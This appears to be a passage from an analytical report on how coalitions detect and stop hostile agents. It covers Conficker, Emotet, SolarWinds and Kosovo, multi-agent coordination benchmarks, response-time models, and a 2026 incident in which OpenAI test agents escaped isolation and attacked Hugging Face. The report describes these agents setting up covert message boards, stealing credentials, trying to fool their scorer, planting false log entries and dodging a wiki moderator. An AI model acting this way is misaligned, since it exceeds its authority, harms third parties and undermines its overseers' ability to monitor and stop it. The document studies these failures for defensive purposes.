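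The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the coalition that fought the worm. Researchers had worked out the formula that generated the addresses, so the defenders could register or block each one before the worm's author could use it. The security firm FireEye had tried this in 2008 against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. FireEye had some help from other companies but could not afford to continue after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

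The Conficker Working Group divided the work among software companies, universities and registries, which run domains such as .com. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees. China's registry blocked the addresses ending in .cn after a local holiday ended. No American company had the authority to block them.

The author responded with a new version, discovered in late February 2009, that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day across 116 domains, starting on April 1. The group had less than three weeks to win over about 110 national registries. If 110 bodies had all dealt with each other directly, there would have been 5,995 pairs, but ICANN acted as a hub and sent each registry a standard briefing. A few replied that local rules forbade the blocking, but the vast majority cooperated, and on April 1 the defenders blocked every address.

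Coordination was about as hard as you would expect from the arithmetic. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the author was reading it. The group split into subgroups, which nearly everyone welcomed, but the subgroups did not always tell each other what they were doing. Most members were volunteers with other jobs, and one said that nobody could force them to do anything "because they'd quit."

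In March, mistakes left two addresses unregistered (three, according to another passage of the review), and some infected machines used them to upgrade to the new version. Such mistakes were hard to avoid. If defenders miss one address in 10,000, they miss one every 40 days when there are 250 addresses a day, and five every day when there are 50,000. Each miss does less damage with 50,000 addresses, though, because each machine with the new version tried only 500 of them. About 1% of those machines would have tried any one missed address that day.

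Members also complained that the US government was free riding, since it read their reports and rarely sent anything back. One interviewee thought that Zeus, another piece of malicious software, had grown so large partly because everybody was working on Conficker.

The group's main goal was to prevent a major attack through the infected machines, and all but one of the interviewees who judged it on that goal called it at least a qualified success. They were judging their own work, and the Rendon Group notes that the malware's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". In April 2009, the author got around the blocked addresses by having infected machines update each other, and spread spam software and fake security warnings this way. Nobody identified the author. At least five million computers remained infected, so the group was still blocking addresses in 2010, and some national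 registries had announced that they would stop.

The group therefore contained the worm without removing it. Against an agent that keeps looking for gaps, containment would work only while every important member keeps contributing. The group had never agreed on an end point, and when interviewed about what they would have done differently, members most often said they would have prepared for a longer fight. They also wanted a formal way of making decisions, better records and a paid staff of two or three.

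### Police in many countries at once

The volunteers could not seize a server or arrest anyone. Police forces can, but each has authority only at home, and criminals who lose servers in one country can carry on from another. Emotet's operators, who sold other criminals access to infected computers, ran their business from several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada got around this problem by jointly taking control of the whole network at once. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated them.

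German investigators began working on the case in August 2018 and took nearly two and a half years to disrupt Emotet, which returned about ten months later, in November 2021. These dates slightly understate what the operation achieved, because the police also removed the software from infected machines. But most of the time went into preparation, and an AI agent that moves its copies every hour would not leave its servers in place that long.

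Police forces concluded that one operation is not enough. In May 2024 an international operation called Endgame targeted several criminal networks of this kind, arresting four people and taking more than 100 servers offline, and the partners ran further rounds in 2025. A standing partnership can reuse its contacts and procedures, so each later round should need less preparation than the first.

### The SolarWinds response

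The US government responded to the SolarWinds intrusion with advantages that the Conficker volunteers lacked, including paid staff, legal powers and a written division of labor. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organizations use to manage their networks. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code. The intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them and compromised nine federal agencies.

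The infected updates had been available since March 2020, but FireEye, which had also fought Srizbi, didn't find the first evidence until November. On December 13, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. Three days later, the government announced a Unified Coordination Group, in which the FBI pursued the attackers, CISA helped the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combined the intelligence, with support from the NSA. The members met daily at first. Officials told GAO that the regular meetings helped, and that information from private firms had let the government see the scale of the attack.

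The response was delayed because agencies held information at different levels of secrecy and passed much of it on by hand. Officials wanted a shared channel other than email. Agencies also lacked evidence, since some kept records of network activity for only 90 or 180 days and others kept none, while the intruders had been inside for months. Of the 12 agencies that reported lessons to GAO, eight said that such gaps had slowed their response. To have these records to combine after an attack, every member of a coalition has to follow a rule about storing them beforehand.

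The coordination group lasted about four months. The White House ended it in April 2021 and returned the remaining work to ordinary procedures (*Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology*, 2021), although CISA was still helping some agencies remove the intruders that summer. One lesson in the statement was to include private companies in leadership and day-to-day work. About ten firms had already joined a second group, which dealt with attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

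The response is good evidence that agencies can start working together within days. But a private company detected the intruder, eight months after the first infected updates, so the response isn't evidence that agencies can detect one together.

### Nineteen governments and one map

NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days and depended on the consent of 19 governments. Commanders asked individual governments to approve sensitive targets, and France in particular objected to some of the targets. American officers complained that this slowed the bombing and made it more predictable. But the consultation probably helped keep all 19 governments behind the campaign until Yugoslavia withdrew its forces, and some of those governments supplied airbases that the United States could not have replaced easily.

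The campaign's worst known mistake shows that extra reviewers are useful only if their sources can reveal the error. On May 7, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. Officials checked the location against several databases, but none had the embassy's current address, so the checks didn't catch the error.

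If one reviewer misses a given mistake with probability 0.2, three reviewers with independent sources all miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, while three who use the same outdated map all miss it 20% of the time. A coalition whose members collect their own information is therefore less likely to miss a mistake. If the hostile agent feeds the bank a false story, a clerk at the supplier may still find the papers odd. This advantage disappears if all the members rely on the same AI service to read those papers.

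### What does the attacker pay?

Experiments have mostly found that coordination adds overhead even among copies of an AI agent, which have no lawyers or national parliaments.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, gave 30 kinds of computing problems to teams of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent saw only its own share of the data and had to submit the answer for the whole team. All members of a team were copies of the same model, and they could exchange direct messages, broadcast to everyone or use shared files, depending on the test. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect everyone's partial results. Others, such as running totals, mainly required exchanges between neighbors. In the hardest, such as sorting one long list, any agent might need data from any other. The best of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, had these success rates:

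| What the problem requires | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent collects partial results | 85% | 69% | 38% | 41% |
| Neighbors exchange results | 62% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Any agent may need any other's data | 36% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Part of this decline comes from the larger teams receiving more data in total, so Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent solved 80% of the hardest problems and the pair solved 41% when the problems were sized for two agents. When they were sized for fifty, the single agent solved 27% and the team solved none.

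The agents exchanged enough messages and, without being told to, formed sensible patterns, such as sending nearly everything to one collector when looking for the largest number. But they were bad at judging when they knew enough and at combining what they knew. One agent submitted its answer after contacting 28 of 100 agents, and got 208 when the correct answer was 114. In another run, a hundred agents gave twelve different answers to the same problem. On the hardest problems, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader could not handle all the incoming data, a problem the joint team's hub also had.

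Small teams have trouble too. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each had to build one feature of the same program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

Teams can also do much better than a single agent if the work divides well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same tools and amount of computing. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis that split into separate parts, and up to 70% worse on planning where each step depended on the last. They attribute much of the loss to a "coordination tax", meaning that a team has to compress its history into messages, while a single agent has all of it available.

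By the study's measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a central agent checking the work amplified them 4.4-fold. An attacker therefore faces much the same choice as the defenders. A central checker catches mistakes, but work has to wait for it, and it becomes one copy that is especially useful for the defenders to find.

These results probably overstate how much coordination would hinder a hostile agent in late 2026. Stronger models have appeared since the tests, and Kim and colleagues kept the total computing budget fixed, whereas a thief with forty rented accounts can use more. An attacker can also tolerate a low success rate if failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them.

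Copies of an AI model that share weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, avoid several of the problems institutions have in working together. They need no data-sharing agreements, and fear of lawsuits doesn't hold them back. If they really have the same aim, they have little reason to veto each other or leave the work to someone else. They can pass on a complete file in seconds, so seven handoffs between copies may lose very little.

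But two copies of a model with the same weights have the same general knowledge of banking, and neither has what the other found in the bank's system this morning unless it gets the message. A common memory helps only if each copy finds the right entry and combines it correctly with the rest. In *Silo-Bench*, shared files were not the best way to communicate for any of the three models. The AI agents that organized themselves in July 2026 had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Tomer Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes their improvised hierarchy as "real but fragile" and reports that agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

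The attacker may need less coordination mainly because its task is easy to divide. In the invented case, stealing from two hundred customers splits into two hundred separate jobs, and one copy can add up the money and place the order. That resembles the easiest problems in *Silo-Bench*. The defenders' task is closer to the hardest problems because they don't know the plan, so any account might be connected to any order at any supplier. They can search for connections with the same models the attacker uses, but they would still need permission to put the records in one place.

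The copies are weakest at resisting shared error, because forty copies of one model are likely to have many of the same blind spots. If the bank finds a decoy account that fools one copy, it has a good chance of fooling the other thirty-nine, at least until one of them notices and warns the rest. The agent can't count on one deception fooling all the defenders, because a forged letter that satisfies the bank may still look wrong to the supplier's clerk.

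## How did organizations fare against AI agents in 2026?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and got deep into its internal systems. OpenAI had started the agents to test the hacking skills of two models, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on the same unreleased research model, and they shared a mistaken idea of how OpenAI would score the test.

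Most of what is known about the attack comes from two reports published on August 26. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both independent research organizations.

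The attack was a loss of control incident, meaning that an AI system acted outside its operators' authority and they could not promptly stop it. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but it did not know until July 20 that they had attacked anybody.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The trouble started during training. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it on a server that supplied approved software to many agents. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed:

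- **May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.
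- **July 5:** The agents' traffic had knocked out the server, and responders found signs of a full takeover. They took the server offline and built a new one.
- **July 7:** OpenAI let the hacking tests resume.

Agents reached the internet again within a day, and on July 8 they set up a new message board by a different method. The new server held none of the old messages, but the research model had trained while the first board was running, which probably made the idea easy to repeat.

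This resembles the agencies' record before September 11, except that one company held all the information. No law kept the team that saw the board in May from telling the people who rebuilt the server in July. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed, or did not see why it mattered. The difficulty of forming coalitions can't explain this. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join the response to such incidents and who may order a pause, which suggests that neither was clear before.

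The company also says that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but such an alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents. The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the break-in and reached people who correctly worked out where the activity came from, yet the break-in still happened.

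### Hugging Face's defense

On July 10, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, a Saturday, agents took the first confidential data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from one foothold to administrator access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

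AI helped detect the intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort alerts from its security systems, and that a connection between several alerts revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. Drexler proposes roughly this division of work.

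Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, about two days after they first obtained data. By then, most of them had already stopped running. According to Wijk and colleagues, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, at about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12. The investigators think an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. The lockout still mattered because the remaining agents kept collecting credentials and opened private source code on July 13. Nobody knows whether Hugging Face could have expelled the whole group at its peak. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

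The defenders also used AI to reconstruct the attack. They gave language models the records of more than 17,000 actions and asked them to build a timeline, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. These were bounded tasks, and the company's account is good evidence that bounded AI can keep up with the volume of records that a machine-speed attack produces.

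But the first models the defenders tried were commercial ones, whose safety filters blocked the analysis. It involved submitting real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers. The switch drew even more attention than the attack, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). A supplier's rules may thus cut off an institution's AI services in the middle of an emergency. Hugging Face advises others to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

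### Whose agents were they?

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it could attribute the attack to an autonomous AI system, but it didn't know which model it was or whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, agents in a later test took over more of OpenAI's internal systems, partly with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The takeover set off an alert, but OpenAI did not at first connect it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack (discussed in Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server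 during its own investigation. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

Some of the evidence had been on OpenAI's own server since July 10, when agents began posting the stolen credentials there. A search of that server on July 17 for messages about Hugging Face would very likely have uncovered the attack. Such a search is an easy bounded task, but someone first had to suspect OpenAI's agents, and the company's question to Hugging Face suggests nobody did.

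OpenAI first described the agents' use of the message board in public on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The delays, counted from the start of each event, were as follows:

| Event | Detection | Attribution to OpenAI's agents | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start the first message board, May 12 | May 26 (14 days) | May 26 (14 days) | August 5 (85 days) |
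| Agents take control of OpenAI's software server, June 26 | June 27 (1 day), full extent July 5 (9 days) | June 27 (1 day) | July 6 (10 days), only the flaw and only to the software's maker |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 11 | By July 13 (2 days) | July 20 (9 days) | July 16 by Hugging Face (5 days), July 21 by OpenAI (10 days) |

Organizations noticed that something was wrong within two weeks, and usually within a day or two. They took longer to connect evidence across two companies, and longest to tell outsiders about a problem that had not yet visibly hurt anyone.

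Stopping the agents also took time, even on OpenAI's own computers. Staff halted the hacking tests on July 20 and reported three days later that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. On July 29 they found and shut down another version still in occasional use.

The agents' aim remained unclear even after it was known whose agents they were. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face summary that treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report describes the aim in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues disagree. They used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking to learn how the scoring worked and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. They did not check the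 classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate. Still, a defender who assumed the wrong aim might have guarded the answer files and left the scoring software open.

### How united were the agents?

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 of them used the new board. Those that did usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, though OpenAI had not intended this. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

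Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had also worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks. They could have submitted those answers and received a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer did not read the records of their work or fail agents that had cheated. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would do both. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

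Tomer Simon, who studies how people communicate in disasters, uses "belief" here only for a claim that agents state and act on. He explains that having hundreds of agents did not correct this belief because, in the known cases, the agents who confirmed it to each other were all repeating the same unchecked reading of the paper. More agreement therefore added no evidence. He argues that a group's coordination, the accuracy of its beliefs and its respect for the limits of its authority are separate matters. These agents coordinated fairly well but did badly on the other two.

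A shared error can help defenders, as the decoy account at the bank would, but this misunderstanding of the scoring harmed them. Agents that understood the scoring would have submitted their answers and probably left Hugging Face alone.

One agent came to direct hundreds of others. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. It had taken over the project from the agent that started the board. That earlier agent had the same task but less computing budget left, and it passed on its notes.

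But other agents, not the directing agent, coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The directing agent lost interest when its helpers found nothing there that served its plans. Removing it would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

The group of agents could change direction much faster than a coalition of institutions. At about 4:40 a.m. UTC on July 11, an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face. By about 6:00, the share of agents taking part was climbing steeply from around 20%. Eventually, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in.

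The agents still had some of a coalition's problems. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to hold off. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but only about 19 had done so by the end of July 13, and at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

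Free riding was rarer than in human coalitions. Many agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. But the agent that invented one such experiment removed it from its own run minutes before finishing, because it could have lost its score. Another agent tried to delay a promised sacrifice by two hours, until a third urged it to honor the commitment.

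Refusals were rare too. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set, and the agent that had proposed the email complied. Only three to six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did. Investigators of human conspiracies often get help from informants, such as the one who recognized the al Qaeda leader Khallad in a photograph, but defenders against AI agents shouldn't count on such help.

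### How reliable is this picture?

The numbers of agents and messages are better supported than the account of the agents' motives. The investigators had a copy of the board's contents and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

However, the investigators depended on other AI agents to interpret all this material. These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the attackers' reasoning look more innocent, or their coordination more impressive, than it was. They found no case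 of the assistants lying but could not rule it out.

This experience makes Hugging Face's AI analysis look a little less reassuring, because a fast summary of 17,000 actions can contain errors that nobody has time to find. But people could not have read the material unaided in six days, so investigators may have to accept some unreliable help and check the most important conclusions.

The agents had also altered some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all apparently small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be about different logs, but either way, investigators should be wary of any log that a capable agent can edit.

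OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, and the agreed questions left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in an earlier post for independent investigations that would also cover the causes of such behavior and could take weeks or months.

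### The wiki and its moderator

A quieter case had begun in May, when agents that OpenAI had given timed web-research tasks started writing on a dormant German-language programming wiki. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. People had edited the wiki only about twenty times in the preceding decade. The agents made roughly 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 invented names, and shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. One agent could use several names, so the number of names is not a count of agents.

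The wiki's moderator, the defender in this case, began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. Agents responded by creating backup pages named to start with "ZZZ", so they would be deleted last. A tireless routine is of limited use if the opponent can see it and plan around it. Deleting pages in random order would have defeated this trick, but someone had to notice the trick before making that change.

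A simple alarm on the number of daily edits could have detected the activity early, because even a hundred in a day would have been extraordinary on that site. It was harder to tell who was responsible. Some accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody could have chosen them. The outside group that reconstructed the case could not determine whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

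Two cases of agents that were meant to work alone but found a way to communicate are more worrying than one. But Simon warns against treating them as independent confirmation, because both groups of agents came from the same developer, OpenAI. Other companies' models might behave differently, and so might OpenAI's own models in normal customer use. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the hacking tests. In preliminary experiments, it found that its usual product instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in those tests, although it was measuring its own product after an embarrassing failure.

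### An adversary that was hardly hiding

The wiki agents worked around their moderator, but the agents in the July attack paid little attention to the people who might stop them. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step, but seldom about how to keep humans from noticing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, some of the remaining ones took it for a fault or an expired login and waited.

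These agents fall well short of the integrated AI adversary in the invented case. They communicated quickly and kept at their task for days, but they worked almost entirely on computer networks and dropped the one recorded plan to approach a person by email. Their goal was also only a test score, so they had no reason to come back months later. An agent with a longer-term goal might have spread its activity over several weeks, or kept quiet after the first alert. These defenders therefore probably could not detect a determined opponent of similar skill much faster than the times in the table.

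The results are also hard to excuse because OpenAI owned the computers, employed the responders and could read the agents' reasoning. It still took ten weeks to get from the first note on the server to a general halt of the hacking tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

OpenAI has since changed its practice of letting a test continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. If AI monitors report something serious, the company now aims to notify people within 30 minutes. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

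The new rule might have stopped the agents on June 27, but that depends on what counts as a false alarm. The staff on call that day had already attributed the activity to a hacking test. Some hacking is normal in such a test, and half an hour may not be enough to find out that the agents have gone beyond the test.

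## Can people decide fast enough?

OpenAI's new rule allows about an hour between an alarm and a pause. Whether an hour is short enough depends on how quickly the damage spreads and how long the agents were active before the alarm.

A defender's response time has four parts. Detection is the time until a person or program notices a problem. Understanding is the time spent finding out what is happening and how far it has spread. Decision is the time until someone with authority chooses a response, including the time a request waits for that person. Action is the time it takes to carry out the choice. In the invented case, the cloud provider notices an odd payment pattern, an analyst traces it to forty accounts, the joint team's officer approves a freeze, and the provider suspends the accounts.

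AI services can make detection, understanding and action much faster, because they can read every log, compare thousands of accounts and suspend a list of them in seconds. But the decision still has to wait for a person, who may be asleep when it is needed.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a hostile agent breaks into computers and doubles the number it controls every six hours. After *t* hours, the number has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/6). If defenders take 72 hours to respond, the number doubles twelve times and reaches 4,096 times its starting value. If they isolate the computers after two hours, it grows by only about 26%.

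The table shows one way to get from 72 hours to two. The doubling time and the hours for each stage are assumptions.

| Stage | People alone | People with AI services | AI services and approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Understanding | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decision | 12 hours | 12 hours | None during the attack |
| Action | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
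| Total | 72 hours | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| Growth factor | 4,096 | About 5 | About 1.26 |

A twelve-hour wait for the officer always quadruples the number of computers the agent holds, but how many computers that adds depends on how fast the other stages are. If the agent starts with ten computers and everything else is fast, the wait raises the total from about 13 to 50. If everything else is slow, it raises the total from 10,240 to 40,960. A decision that takes ten minutes adds only about 2%, so the officer's thinking time does little harm as long as the decision doesn't have to wait until morning to begin.

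If the number doubled once a day, it would be eight times as large after 72 hours. Many threats do not grow this way. Thefts from a bank may continue at the same rate, a worm runs out of vulnerable machines, and a spy may prefer to stay in one network. When the invented agent orders laboratory equipment, the defenders have until it is delivered to act.

### How fast are attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model finished in 6 of 10. However, the attacker starts inside the network, which has no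 active defenders.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the estimated doubling time was eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the longest test task is only 12 hours, so AISI could not say whether a faster trend had begun. These figures measure how much work a model can do alone, not how long an attack takes, which may be much shorter or longer than the human time.

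OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in an outside test, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. Hardening systems in advance still seems to protect some of them, even against a fast attacker.

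Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing data from a database took two to six hours of the AI's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

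These attackers divided the work much as Drexler would have defenders divide it. People chose the targets and approved each escalation, and AI did the work in between. Even if people spent ten minutes on approvals for every hour of AI work, approvals would take only a seventh of the total time. A defending official with a prepared file could presumably decide as quickly, but might need to be more careful, because wrongly freezing accounts cuts innocent customers off from their money, while a useless attack only wastes some of the attackers' time.

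The attackers also had to check the AI's claims, because it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic needed ten days to map the operation, even with its own AI helping to analyze the data. Meanwhile, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so it did not have to understand the whole operation before acting.

Another measure is how soon attackers exploit a software flaw. The figures come mostly from companies that sell security services, which have some interest in alarming their customers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which uses data from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, puts the average time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning attackers typically used a flaw about a week before a patch existed. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.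 The security firm Rapid7 instead measures the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) reports that this time fell from 8.5 days to 5.0.

Faster patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the patch, so defenders also have to detect and isolate intruders. AI does not explain most of this change so far, since Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures.

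Criminals have also become quicker at handing victims over to one another. The median time between a break-in by one group and the handoff to a second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders can also save time by making arrangements beforehand.

### How fast are defenders?

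In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The doubling model does not describe the typical intrusion, because doubling every six hours for 14 days would turn one compromised computer into more machines than exist.

AI agents may be hard to detect with ordinary tools. When AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. This was only one product in one exercise, but a defender who relies on that product should probably not count on a two-hour response.

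A British government service gives some idea of how much automation can help with repairs. It scans 6,000 public bodies for flaws, alerts the one responsible, explains the repair and tracks it until it is finished. According to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, the median time from alert to repair fell from 50 days to 8 for flaws in internet address records, and from 53 days to 32 for other flaws. The government was advertising its own program, but even its figures show a much smaller improvement for the other flaws, and organizations still had to make the repairs themselves.

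Elsewhere, patching has slowed. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also reports that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list, down from 38% a year earlier.

In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix the highest-risk flaws within three days, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). That is the same as the 72 hours in the model, and would be far too slow against an attack that doubled every six hours. But patching times are a poor guide to how fast people can decide in an emergency, because staff have to test patches and fit them in among other jobs. Disconnecting a computer is much quicker than repairing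 it. Hugging Face, for example, locked out the agents in about two days.

### Authority that arrived too late

The air defense on the morning of September 11, 2001, is an unusually well-documented case of people trying to decide within minutes. Under the rules of the time, a report of a hijacking had to go to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and then to the Pentagon. The defense secretary's office had to approve military help before the order could go to a regional air-defense sector. The sector's fighters would then follow the airliner at a distance, because the rules assumed an ordinary hijacking and did not provide for intercepting the plane.

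The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* reconstructs the response to the hijacking of American Airlines Flight 11. At about 8:25 a.m., a controller in Boston heard a hijacker's voice from the plane. Boston's staff skipped the chain of command and called the air-defense sector directly at 8:38. A general told the sector to launch fighters and "get permission later". Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center less than nine minutes after Boston's call, which was the longest warning the military had of any of the four hijackings. The fighters had not yet taken off, and the sector still did not know where the plane was.

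United Airlines Flight 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, before anyone had authorized pilots to shoot it down:

- **10:07:** The air-defense sector first heard that hijackers had taken the plane.
- **Between 10:10 and 10:15:** A military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney that the plane was 80 miles from Washington and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney agreed at once. The Secret Service was following a projected path on a display and did not know that the plane had crashed.
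- **10:31:** The authority reached the sector. Officers there were unsure what the pilots should do with it and did not pass it on.

Cheney decided in seconds, but his order took at least a quarter of an hour to reach the sector and never reached the pilots it was meant for. If Flight 93 had flown on, it would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, before the order reached the sector. A shared radar picture and a direct line to the pilots might have made a difference, but a faster decision by Cheney would not have.

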